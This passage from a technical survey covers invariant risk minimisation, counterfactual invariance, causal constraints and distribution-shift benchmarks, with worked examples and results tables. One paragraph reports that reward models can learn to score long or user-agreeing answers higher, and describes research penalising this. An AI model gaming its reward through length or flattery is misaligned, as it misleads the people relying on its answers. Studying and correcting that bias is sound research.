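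| Method | Output if shape and colour agree | Output if they disagree | Loss, colour 80% | Loss, colour 75% | Loss, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, slope penalty with very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The rule in the last row depends on colour more than the ERM rule does, yet its slope is zero in both training environments. In the first environment, the ideal outputs are 0.95 and 0.38. The actual outputs are slightly too high when the features agree and too low when they disagree. These errors cancel, so multiplying all the outputs by a common factor brings no improvement. The rule stays the same however many environments are added, provided colour matches more than 72% of the time in each.

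All three rules base their yes-or-no answers on shape, so they are equally accurate, and the harm is to how confident they are. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these percentages, the slope penalty did about as well as ERM rather than worse. With the original percentages, where colour was the stronger signal, it did clearly better than ERM. The failure therefore depends on which feature is stronger and how much the environments differ, which someone with an unfamiliar dataset may not know.

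The exact constraint has weaknesses too. In a finite sample, no relation is exactly the same in two environments. When Kamath and colleagues changed the match rates in three environments by half a point or less, to imitate sampling error, the only useful-looking solution disappeared, leaving a rule that always outputs zero. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such errors better, but they knew of no principled way to choose it. They also describe a process with two invariant features, where the feature with the lower training loss has the higher loss in the worst new environment.

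A relation that is stable across the training environments can still change in later ones. Kamath and colleagues treat each environment as a value of a parameter. If the probabilities merely vary continuously with the parameter, a relation can hold over the first quarter of the parameter's range and then fail, like the curve that follows $y=x$ up to 0.39 and then goes flat. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, which roughly means that their behaviour on any short stretch fixes them everywhere, two environments are almost always enough to rule this out when inputs and labels have finitely many values. Generalising from the training environments to a new one therefore requires an assumption about how environments can differ.

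### Later repairs

A popular variant, risk extrapolation, penalises differences in risk between environments instead of slopes. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reject the right features when hard cases are more common in one environment. For example, if smoking affects a diagnosis in the same way everywhere but one hospital has more smokers, even the ideal rule may have a different average error there. The paper's method weights patients so that the invariant features have the same distribution in the environments being compared. The proof that it works covers a linear setting and still requires more environments than spurious features.

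Large networks can fit the training data so closely that little error is left for the penalty to act on. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that forcing a network to use few of its connections throughout training reduces this overfitting and improves on earlier methods by up to 29% on some datasets.

The choice of solver also affects the results. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), the slope penalty had a test loss of 0.69 with one solver on one version of the coloured digits, the same as always answering 50%, and 0.47 with another. The paper's alternative, which keeps the average feature for each label constant across environments, reached 0.29, close to the 0.24 of a model with access to the right answer. For linear models with observed variables, *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025)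 describes EILLS, a method that penalises any dependence between a rule's errors and the inputs it uses.

Recent work puts more effort into obtaining environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text and deliberately creates training sets that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. Cheng (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, builds groups of problems with the same logical structure, because collections of reasoning problems don't come sorted that way. In both cases the researchers decide in advance what should count as irrelevant, and that decision takes the place of a record of environments. *ProME* (2026) instead infers environments while the representation is still being learned. The theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that such a method must assume something about which features are spurious. A fair test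 would include a paired dataset where that assumption is false.

### Does a larger dataset remove the ambiguity?

Developers of large models usually pool all the data they can collect. Some AI safety researchers have argued that even enough varied data won't make environments unnecessary when something unrecorded affects the relation between the input and the label.

Suppose that 60% of patients with a cough have flu during an outbreak and 10% do otherwise, and that the records don't mention outbreaks. If half the coughs in the pooled records come from outbreaks, the best estimate from the pool is 35%, but the correct figure for a clinic in an outbreak is 60%. More records with the same mix only make the 35% more precise. Including that clinic's own records barely helps if they are a small part of the pool and aren't labeled as coming from that clinic.

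The argument doesn't apply when the input determines the label and the data contain the right exceptions. If the labels have no errors, one cow on sand is enough to eliminate the background rule, and a larger collection is more likely to contain one. With noisy labels, a few exceptions are not enough, but the mix of environments can still change which feature ERM uses. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, ERM uses colour, no matter how many images there are. If colour matches the label 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other, the pooled rate is 50%, so colour is useless and ERM uses shape.

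Zheng and Teng (2026) defend empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*. In one example, a cause produces the label with noise of variance $b$, and the label produces an effect with noise of variance $c$. ERM gives the cause a fraction $c/(b+c)$ of its correct weight and the effect a weight of $b/(b+c)$. With $b=1$ and $c=99$, the effect's weight is only 0.01. Zheng and Teng conclude that large shifts between training environments bring ERM close to the invariant rule, and they report that accuracy on coloured digits rose in proportion to the size of the shift.

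The result is useful, but the formula suggests that ERM is helped in this example because the spurious feature is a poor predictor in the pooled data. Large shifts are one way for that to happen, but a large $c$ that is the same in every environment would give the same weights with no shift at all. Zheng and Teng also assume that no hidden variable disturbs the relation between cause and label, and they acknowledge that real data often violate this assumption. Their result therefore does not change the conclusion about the outbreak example.

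Even when data from different environments are pooled, a large model may be able to infer the hidden variable if the records contain traces of it. For example, the records may contain dates, or show forty coughing patients in one morning, and a model that processes them together could infer that there is an outbreak. Such traces play much the same role as the extra information $Z$, and the model can use them without anyone sorting the data into environments. The table with two features and a label has no such traces, so a model cannot infer the hidden variable from it. More context can also do harm. In the 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues on nested calculations, the models that processed the whole record were the ones that learned the planted shortcuts.

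Another reply is that language models learn about causes from text. Medical papers state that flu causes coughs, and many of them report randomised trials. A model trained on these papers has the results of experiments without running any, so the limits on what can be learned by passively observing two variables don't apply to it directly. People learn most of what they know about causes this way too. A model with this knowledge could guess, as a person would, that an animal's shape matters to its name and the ground doesn't.

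Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a model's earlier training affects how it interprets a new, ambiguous dataset, though not always for good reasons. TimesFM, the forecasting model that Aguilar and colleagues tested, continued a polynomial as a sine wave, which would have been a good guess if the process had been periodic. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, an instruction that explained an unwanted habit often kept a model from adopting it, but an instruction to hate owls worked as well as one to love them.

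Neither reply conflicts with the theorem of Lin and colleagues, which is about what the pooled examples can determine without further assumptions. Using a pretrained model adds assumptions, which may be very good for photographs of cows. For the coloured digits, prior knowledge would presumably favour shape, since people name digits by their shape. That would be the wrong choice in the dataset where colour determines the label.

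## Matching the training constraint to the expected change

IRM favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Other methods favour features that are equally common in every environment, either across all cases or among cases with the same label. A feature can meet one of these constraints and violate another, so choosing a method means guessing which constraint the right features meet. Which one they meet depends on how the unwanted attribute, such as the colour of an image or the hospital that took it, became associated with the label.

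### Essays on blue and white paper

A school wants to predict from scans of exam essays which ones passed. Half the essays are good and half are poor, and quality affects the result. Each scan also shows whether the paper is blue or white. Kaur and colleagues distinguish four ways such an attribute can relate to the label:

- Students take paper from a mixed pile, so colour and result are independent.
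- The office copies the marked essays before scanning them, and uses blue paper for 75% of passes and 25% of fails. The result causes the colour.
- The morning session uses blue paper and has a lenient examiner, who passes every good essay and half the poor ones. The afternoon session uses white paper and has a strict examiner, who passes half the good essays and no poor ones. Colour and result share a cause, the session.
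- Colour is random at first, but the archive then throws away two-thirds of the passes on white paper and two-thirds of the fails on blue paper. Selection links colour and result.

In every version, good essays pass 75% of the time and poor ones 25%. Whenever colour and result are linked, 75% of the essays on blue paper pass, compared with 25% on white paper. The three kinds of link differ in how colour relates to quality, so someone who compared only colours and results couldn't tell them apart.

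Judea Pearl's rule for reading independences off a causal graph, d-separation, shows how. List every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. On a given path, a variable is a common effect if both neighbouring arrows point into it. A path is closed if

- we hold fixed some variable on it that isn't a common effect, or
- it contains a common effect, and we hold fixed neither that variable nor anything it causes.

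Among cases that share the fixed values, the two variables are independent if every path between them is closed and normally dependent if any path is open.

In all four versions, a path connects quality to colour through the scan, but it is closed because the scan is a common effect of the two. The table shows any other path between quality and colour, and the share of essays that are good.

| Link between colour and result | Other path from quality to colour | Good essays on blue, white | Same, among passes |
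|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50%, 50% | 75%, 75% |
| Result causes colour | quality → result → colour | 62.5%, 37.5% | 75%, 75% |
| Shared cause | quality → result ← session → colour | 50%, 50% | 67%, 100% |
| Selection | quality → result → kept ← colour | 62.5%, 37.5% | 75%, 75% |

When the result causes the colour, the path is open until we hold the result fixed. With a shared cause, the path is closed until we hold the result fixed, because the result is a common effect. For example, an essay that passed on white paper satisfied the strict examiner, so it must be good. With selection, the common effect is whether an essay was kept. Every essay in the archive was kept, so the path is open from the start, and holding the result fixed closes it.

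A representation $\Phi$ that depends only on quality has the same independences as quality. If colour and result share a cause, it should be independent of colour outright, $\Phi(X)\perp A$. If the result causes the colour or selection links them, it should be independent of colour given the result, $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid Y$. If colour and result are not linked, it should satisfy both.

### What the wrong constraint does

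Suppose the result causes the colour, but the school requires predictions to be unconditionally independent of colour. Good essays are more common on blue paper, so a rule based on quality alone would pass more of the essays on blue paper and violate the constraint. One of the best rules that meets the constraint passes every good essay on white paper but only 60% of the good ones on blue paper. It is right 65% of the time, while the rule based on quality is right 75% of the time, so the constraint discards useful information.

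Now suppose the two share a cause, and the school requires independence given the result. The best rule that meets this constraint passes all good essays on blue paper, 75% of good essays on white, 25% of poor essays on blue and no poor essays on white. It is right 75% of the time, as often as the rule that follows quality, so its training accuracy does not reveal that it still uses the colour. If the two sessions swap paper, its accuracy falls to 62.5%, while the rule that follows quality stays at 75%.

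Kaur and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a predictor violates an independence that the causal features satisfy, then its error is higher under some new distribution in which the attribute and label are linked differently. No single independence constraint holds for all four relations, so an algorithm that always uses the same one must fail on some dataset, even when there is only one attribute. The theorem shows that meeting the right constraint is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

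The choice is easier if the label causes the features. For example, a disease causes shadows on an X-ray, and the hospital may be associated with the disease because both depend on where people live. The path from shadows to hospital is shadows ← disease ← area → hospital. The disease is no longer a common effect, so holding it fixed closes the path. Kaur and colleagues show that independence given the label is then correct for all three kinds of link. In both settings, if the relevant features are more common in some environments, one must also compare cases within the same environment.

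### Changing one part of the input

People often test a language model by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review, and checking whether the prediction changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. Let $X(a)$ be the input we would have seen if the attribute had been $a$ and everything else had been the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

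$$f(X(a))=f(X(a'))\quad\text{for all values } a, a'.$$

Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive independences that every such predictor must satisfy. They reach the same pair of constraints: independence given the label if the label causes the text, and outright independence if the text causes the label and the attribute shares a cause with the label. (Researchers on fairness know these as equalized odds and demographic parity, and usually treat them as rival definitions.) For a yes-or-no attribute, the corresponding penalties are

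$$d\big(P(f(X)\mid A=0),\,P(f(X)\mid A=1)\big)$$

and

$$\sum_y d\big(P(f(X)\mid A=0,Y=y),\,P(f(X)\mid A=1,Y=y)\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions that is zero only if they are identical.

They tested both penalties by training BERT, an early language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing. In one experiment, the label was the review's score and the attribute was a random bit that changed the spelling of "the" and "a". Reviewers write the text to explain the score, so the matching constraint is independence given the label. With that penalty, switching the spelling changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the outright penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and strong versions of the penalty made the model less accurate.

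In a more natural pair of tasks, the attribute was whether the review was positive. In one task, the label was whether readers found the review helpful, which the text causes. In the other, it was whether the product was in the clothing category, which causes the text. The researchers then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks, but the outright penalty made the category predictions more sensitive than with no penalty.

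The matching penalty also helped when the association between the label and the attribute changed. The two matched 30% of the time in training. When they matched 80% of the time in testing, the helpfulness predictor trained without a penalty did worse than guessing. The matching penalty prevented most of this drop in accuracy, but it slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training data.

These experiments support the theory, but the researchers built much of the structure they were testing. For example, they created the association with helpfulness by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews. The MNLI dataset is closer to a natural test. Its annotators received a sentence and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a second sentence to fit, so the label causes the text. They often used words like "not" for contradictions. The penalty given the label greatly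 improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but the outright penalty didn't.

### Independence without invariance

Suppose half of all essays have an even number of pages, whatever their paper colour or result. A rule passes even-length essays on blue paper and odd-length essays on white paper. It passes half the essays of each colour, both overall and among those with the same result, so it satisfies both constraints, even though switching any essay to the other colour of paper would reverse the rule's decision.

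Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that this is a general problem. For yes-or-no predictions, no set of independences limits how often changing the attribute would change the prediction. In their simplest example, one binary variable may affect another, and the second is 1 half the time whatever the first is. These data are consistent with two observationally equivalent processes, one in which changing the first variable never alters the second and one in which it always does.

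Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on their experiments to show that the penalties work in practice. Neural networks probably don't often learn rules like the one about page numbers. But if someone can produce altered examples, as with swapped adjectives, testing the model on them gives evidence the penalty can't provide.

### Changing colour and rotation together

Kaur and colleagues turned their theorem into a method called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user states how each attribute relates to the label, or supplies a causal graph. CACM uses d-separation to find the independences this implies, then adds a penalty to the usual ERM loss for violating them.

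Their main test combines two attributes with different relations to the label. The images are the coloured digits from the IRM experiment, where the label causes the colour, but the colour usually doesn't match the label in the test environment. The digits are also rotated, by 15 or 60 degrees in training and 90 in testing, and the rotation is independent of the label. The table shows test accuracy.

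| Method | Only colour changes | Only rotation changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

None of the 15 other methods tested, including ERM and IRM, reached 50% when both attributes changed. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect shape rule 75%, so CACM's 54% is still poor. CACM also received the colour of every training image, which the other methods did not. On a simulated dataset, Kaur and colleagues gave the attribute to the other methods too. The best of them scored 80% and CACM scored 89%, so the extra information explains only part of CACM's advantage.

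These results all come from constructed data. CACM also did best on photographs of toys and on birds pasted onto new backgrounds, but the researchers had created those associations too and knew the correct relation. The experiments show that the right constraint helps when researchers know which constraint is right.

### When only the environment is known

CACM needs a record of each attribute, but often people know which clinic took an image without knowing what differs between clinics. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) describes a system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied, and possible reasons included the lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

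They study shifts in which the spurious factors affect the input but not the label, and a hidden common cause links those factors to the label. The environment changes only how common each value of the hidden cause is. They prove that just three families of causal graph fit this description, and each has its own constraint:

- If the label causes the features, as eye disease causes damaged vessels, the right features are equally common in every clinic among patients with the same diagnosis.
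- If the features cause the label and the hidden cause also affects the label directly, the right features are equally common in every environment. Upbeat people might both write cheerful reviews and find more reviews helpful, for instance.
- If the hidden cause affects the label only through the features, the probability of the label given the right features is the same everywhere. This is the case that suits IRM.

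The paper's experiment shows that a small difference between data-generating processes can matter. Each example has two binary features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% to 95% of the time in four training environments and 10% in the test environment. Label frequency also varies widely across the training environments. In one process, it varies directly, and the label causes the shape. In the other, it varies because the shape, which causes the label, changes in frequency.

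When the label caused the shape, IRM learned to predict "positive" only if both features indicated it, a rule that would be right 42.5% of the time in the test environment. With the examples weighted so that both labels were equally common in every environment, IRM learned to follow shape and got 75%. When the shape caused the label, ordinary IRM got 75%, and the weighted version always returned zero. Balancing the labels in this experiment therefore amounts to assuming that the label causes the shape, though many people do it routinely, as if it were a technical detail.

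### Where knowledge of the change comes from

Correlations alone don't show which features are spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" go with a positive opinion. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. Readers can tell this because they know the language and something about people, and Eisenstein argues that any useful definition of spuriousness must rely on such knowledge.

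The best source is often a record of how someone made the dataset. The researchers who made the bird pictures chose a water or land background according to the type of bird, so the label causes the background. In a collection of satellite images, Kaur and colleagues treat the year as independent of land use, but they treat the region as sharing a cause with land use, because some kinds of land are over-represented where images are easy to collect. In a collection of tissue samples, they treat the hospital as independent of the diagnosis, since hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue.

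Experts may disagree about such judgements, but the disagreement doesn't always matter. Kaur and colleagues mention a medical model that used whether a patient was lying down. They say that position and the disease share a cause, but one could equally say that being very ill makes people lie down. If the disease causes what the scan shows, both answers lead to the same constraint, independence given the label.

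Kaur and colleagues think that mentions of demographic groups in online comments share a cause with the label "toxic". The right constraint then depends on who supplied the label, as it does with handwritten digits. It is unconditional independence if the label records an annotator's reading of the comment, and independence given the label if it records the writer's intention.

Data from several environments can answer part of the question. A standard test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. To find out which kind of link exists, Kaur and colleagues give a procedure with two more tests:

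1. If the label is independent of the environment given the attribute, the link is selection.
2. If not, and the input is independent of the environment given the attribute and the label, the label causes the attribute.
3. Otherwise, they share a cause.

This works only if the researchers have recorded every attribute, all the linked attributes have the same kind of link, and the causal features are equally common in every environment. Suppose the environments are schools, and one school has better writers. Writing quality then connects the school to both the result and the scan, so both tests find dependence, and the procedure returns "shared cause" whatever the true link is. Kaur and colleagues say that in this more general case the observed data can't distinguish the three kinds of link, so someone has to specify which one applies. They point out that this is still much less to specify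 than a full causal graph.

### Trying to learn the structure automatically

Researchers have since tried to reduce the need for human judgement. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) estimates how much each attribute affects the label and penalises the model for relying on attributes with little effect. On images of digits where rotation had no effect on the label, the estimate became less accurate as the correlation between rotation and the label grew stronger. The method is therefore least reliable for the attributes that a model is most likely to rely on by mistake.

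In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to choose among Wang and Veitch's three constraints during training. Their method measures how badly the current features violate each constraint and gives the most weight to the one they violate least. They reason that features can meet the right constraint and still predict well, whereas meeting a wrong one reduces accuracy. But in the essay example with a shared cause, the best rule under the wrong constraint was just as accurate as the right rule.

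On simulated data, the method picked the correct structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples. On data generated from published causal networks, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs. Always giving the same answer would have been right for at most three of the five benchmarks. The method assumes that one of the three structures is correct and that the environments differ enough to separate them.

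The results on coloured digits are less convincing. The method reached 45.2% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 27.2% for ERM, but even 45.2% is worse than guessing. In 92% of runs, it classified the label as the cause of the features, which Behnam and Wang count as correct. Yet the two labels are about equally common in each training environment, so the digit's shape meets all three constraints. Wang and Veitch note that a simplified version of this dataset fits either causal direction.

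On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method chose different structures depending on which style the researchers left out of training, even though all the pictures were labelled in the same way. Its own check rejected all three constraints as exact descriptions. The method was on average 2.1 points more accurate than ERM when most of the network was frozen, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs (95.0% compared with 95.1%).

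Other researchers apply counterfactual invariance to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models can learn to give higher scores to answers that are long or that agree with the user. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty based on Veitch and colleagues' definition and reports less bias of both kinds. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features, and its model's scores for maths answers hardly varied with length. Both methods rely on a prior decision that length shouldn't affect the score.

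### How much a wrong guess costs

That decision can be wrong. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Enthusiasm therefore affects helpfulness through the detail. A predictor that must be invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the detail too, even if the detail would be useful in every environment.

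If the attribute is irrelevant, one can sometimes avoid choosing a constraint by changing the attribute directly, for instance by recolouring the scans. Wang and Veitch prove that this gives the best invariant predictor under any of their three structures, provided that the alterations cover every value of the spurious factors and change nothing else, and that the model must give all versions of an input the same representation. In practice, it is hard to know what to leave alone, because changing a bird's colour, for example, may turn it into another species.

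*Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that explicit assumptions about a shift often oversimplify reality, and it tries to do without them. The objection is fair, but an approximately correct constraint can still be better than none. Kaur and colleagues compared the correct constraint with three incorrect ones in the experiment with toys, where the label caused the lighting and different environments contained different toys.

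| Penalty for dependence between features and lighting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Outright | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Given the label | 79.7% |
| Given the label, within each environment | 85.4% |

Even the worst incorrect constraint beat ERM by seven points, but the researchers had tuned the strength of each penalty using data from the test distribution. When they strengthened the penalty that compared toys within each environment but ignored the label, accuracy fell below 40%, while the correct constraint worked about equally well at every strength they tried. Such a drop would be a useful warning that the constraint is wrong, but seeing it requires labelled examples from the new distribution.

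## How well assumptions about change work on real data

In most of the experiments where the right constraint helped, the researchers had created the spurious association themselves, so they knew how it would change. With real data, someone has to guess how associations will change. If such guesses are reasonably accurate, methods that rely on them should beat ERM, which assumes that nothing will change.

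*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports the best-known test of how well assumptions about change work on real data. Its testbed, DomainBed, compares ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM, on seven collections of images. Each collection comes from several environments, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

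ERM averaged 67.0% on the hidden environments. The best specialised method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, averaged 67.2%, and IRM averaged 66.0%. On four of the collections, ERM beat the best previously published result by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more data augmentation and careful tuning. Some of the gains reported in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned ERM.

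Assumptions also helped ERM. For most of the collections, the training program randomly cropped and mirrored the images and changed or removed their colours. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of such augmentation as "feature removal", because a model that sees the same label on every altered version learns to ignore whatever the program altered. Randomly changing colours therefore builds in the assumption that colour doesn't determine the label.

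The comparison also provides little evidence about how well IRM handles the change it guards against. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that in six of the seven collections, the environment affects how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. The exception is the coloured digits, where IRM had originally done far better than ERM, but the two tied at about 52% in DomainBed.

### Choosing the settings

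The tie on the coloured digits results largely from how the researchers chose each method's settings, such as the weight $\lambda$ in IRM. Researchers usually keep the settings that give the best accuracy on held-out data, but under distribution shift it isn't obvious which data to hold out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three choices of held-out data.

| Data used to choose settings | What this assumes | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven |
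|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training environments | New data resemble the training data | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | The new environment comes from the same source of environments | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Part of the test environment | Labelled examples from it are available | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

When the hidden environment is the one where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, a colour rule scores about 85% on held-out images from the other two environments, and a shape rule scores at most 75%. Choosing settings by accuracy on those images therefore rejects a network that follows shape, even if some value of $\lambda$ produces one. In the other two splits, the training environments have opposite colour associations that nearly cancel, so ERM should follow shape anyway. A learner that follows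 colour in the first split and shape in the other two would average $(10+75+75)/3$, or 53%, which is about what both methods scored.

When the settings for both methods were chosen using data from the test environment, IRM was almost 12 points better. This comparison is fairer than the original, in which only IRM's settings were chosen that way. It is still unrealistic, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge, because anyone with labelled examples from the new environment could simply train on them. But it shows that IRM could find something close to the shape rule, and that the usual way of choosing settings did not select it.

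Leaving out each training environment in turn seems closer to the real goal, but it leaves too little to train on when there are only three environments. One is hidden for the final test and another is left out, so each model trains on a single environment, where a spurious feature is exactly as stable as an invariant one.

More recent work has found similar problems in tabular data that changes over time. Cai and Ye, in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, identify how people split data for training and validation as a key reason neural networks do badly on this data. A random split of ten years of hospital records, for instance, tests a model on the same years it trained on, while holding out the last year tests it on at least some drift. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* describes how to search the existing data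 for a split whose two parts differ as much as possible in selected summary characteristics. This is a substitute for data from the new environment when nobody has any. The choice of characteristics is an assumption about what will change. For example, a split that maximises the difference in patients' ages wouldn't show how a model performs after a hospital buys new equipment.

### Sorting benchmarks by the kind of shift

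An average over seven collections could hide methods that help with one kind of change and hurt with another. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore sorted image datasets by two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the new data have features that never occurred in training, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. In a correlation shift, the features occurred in training, but their relation to the label has changed.

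They define a measure for each, using features that don't determine the label. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the new one. For a feature with separate values $z$, diversity shift is half the sum of $|p(z)-q(z)|$ over the values that occur in only one of the two. Correlation shift is a sum over the values that occur in both:

$$\frac12\sum_z\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|.$$

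If two colours are equally common and go from matching the label 90% of the time to 10%, each colour contributes $0.5\times1.6=0.8$ to the sum, and the correlation shift is half the sum, or 0.8. If every new image has a blue tint that no training image had, the diversity shift is 1.

Ye and colleagues ran ERM and 15 other methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. They gave a method +1 for each dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and −1 for each where it was below.

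| Method | What it does | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Hides the features the network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Matches the distribution of features across environments | +2 | −1 |
| IRM | Looks for features with the same best classifier everywhere | −1 | 0 |
| Risk extrapolation | Penalises differences in risk between environments | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to environments with larger errors | −1 | +1 |

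No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift, but the scores make the evidence that the best method depends on the kind of shift look stronger than it is. On one dataset, ERM's error bar was 0.0, so CORAL earned a point for an accuracy of 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. Under correlation shift, risk extrapolation and GroupDRO earned points only on the coloured digits, where GroupDRO's accuracy was 32.5% against ERM's 29.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. On photographs of faces and of animals and vehicles, neither method differed from ERM by more than the error bar.

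Estimating the two measures also requires labelled data from both the training and the test environment, and someone who has both can just try the methods instead. The distinction is still useful for describing an expected shift, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) continues to use it.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* by creating the shifts themselves. In each of six image datasets, they picked a label and one other attribute, then made the attribute correlate with the label in training, made some of its values rare, or left some values out. They tested 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models.

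The ranking of methods changed with the type of shift. When the attribute correlated with the label, the best method was CycleGAN, a network that redraws each training image with a different value of the attribute. When some values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet was best. The ranking also depended on the dataset. When some values were missing, pretraining was among the best methods overall, but not on microscope images of tissue or pictures from wildlife cameras. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on the tissue images. The choice of label also affected the results. In a dataset of simple coloured shapes, every method was perfectly accurate on unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not on unseen colours when the task was to name the shape.

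Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone, and recommend focusing on cases where people know something about the shift. Their results support this, since redrawing images requires knowing which attribute to change and worked best against the shift it suited.

Pretraining makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues started most of their networks from ImageNet weights, but not the networks for photographs of animals and vehicles, because ImageNet contains many of the same classes. The problem is bigger for a model pretrained on much of the web. Its training data probably included many sketches and cartoons, so a good score on "unseen" sketches may only mean that the test contained no shift for it. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) uses in-context learning, where a pretrained model reads labelled examples as part of its input, on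 tabular data that change over time. Such a model's assumptions about drift come from its pretraining, so its users didn't choose them and may not be able to inspect them.

### How often the relation itself changes

The relation between a photograph and its label rarely changes, because the photograph usually contains what determines the label. A row in a table can leave out much of that information, so its relation to the label can change more easily. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, asked how much of the drop in model performance under real shifts in tabular data comes from a change in the inputs, $P(x)$, and how much from a change in the relation, $P(y\mid x)$.

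They separate the two by evaluating a model on a mix of inputs that are common in both sources. With the mix held fixed, any remaining difference in accuracy must come from the relation. The last column of the table below shows how well a model's accuracy in the training source predicted its accuracy in the new one, across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. A value of 1 means perfect prediction.

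| Data and shift | Fall in accuracy | Share due to a changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

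The researchers created the shift in the last row by resampling, because they found few natural shifts in which changed inputs accounted for most of the fall in accuracy. They looked at 169 pairs of places or times between which accuracy fell by more than eight points. The changed relation accounted for most of the fall in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87.2% according to its results. Since they selected pairs with large falls, these percentages don't measure how often the relation changes in general.

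Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the cause. People with the same job and education can have different incomes in California and Puerto Rico because of the local economy, which the census form doesn't record. The weights for covariate shift can't correct this.

If only the inputs change, the model that does best where it was trained will probably do well elsewhere. For the accident data, accuracy in California barely predicted accuracy in Oregon (last column), so it was a poor guide for choosing settings. The ranking of algorithms also varied with how the relation between inputs and labels changed, so knowing that the relation will change isn't enough to pick a method. Liu and colleagues found that choosing settings with a small amount of labelled data from the new place helped a great deal.

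### Causal features against all features

If relations between the inputs and the label often change, it seems sensible to use only the inputs that cause the label, since a causal relation should be more stable than a coincidental one. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a set of yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a shift between the training and test data. In one task, a model is trained on surveys from most of the US to predict who voted in presidential elections, then tested on surveys from the South.

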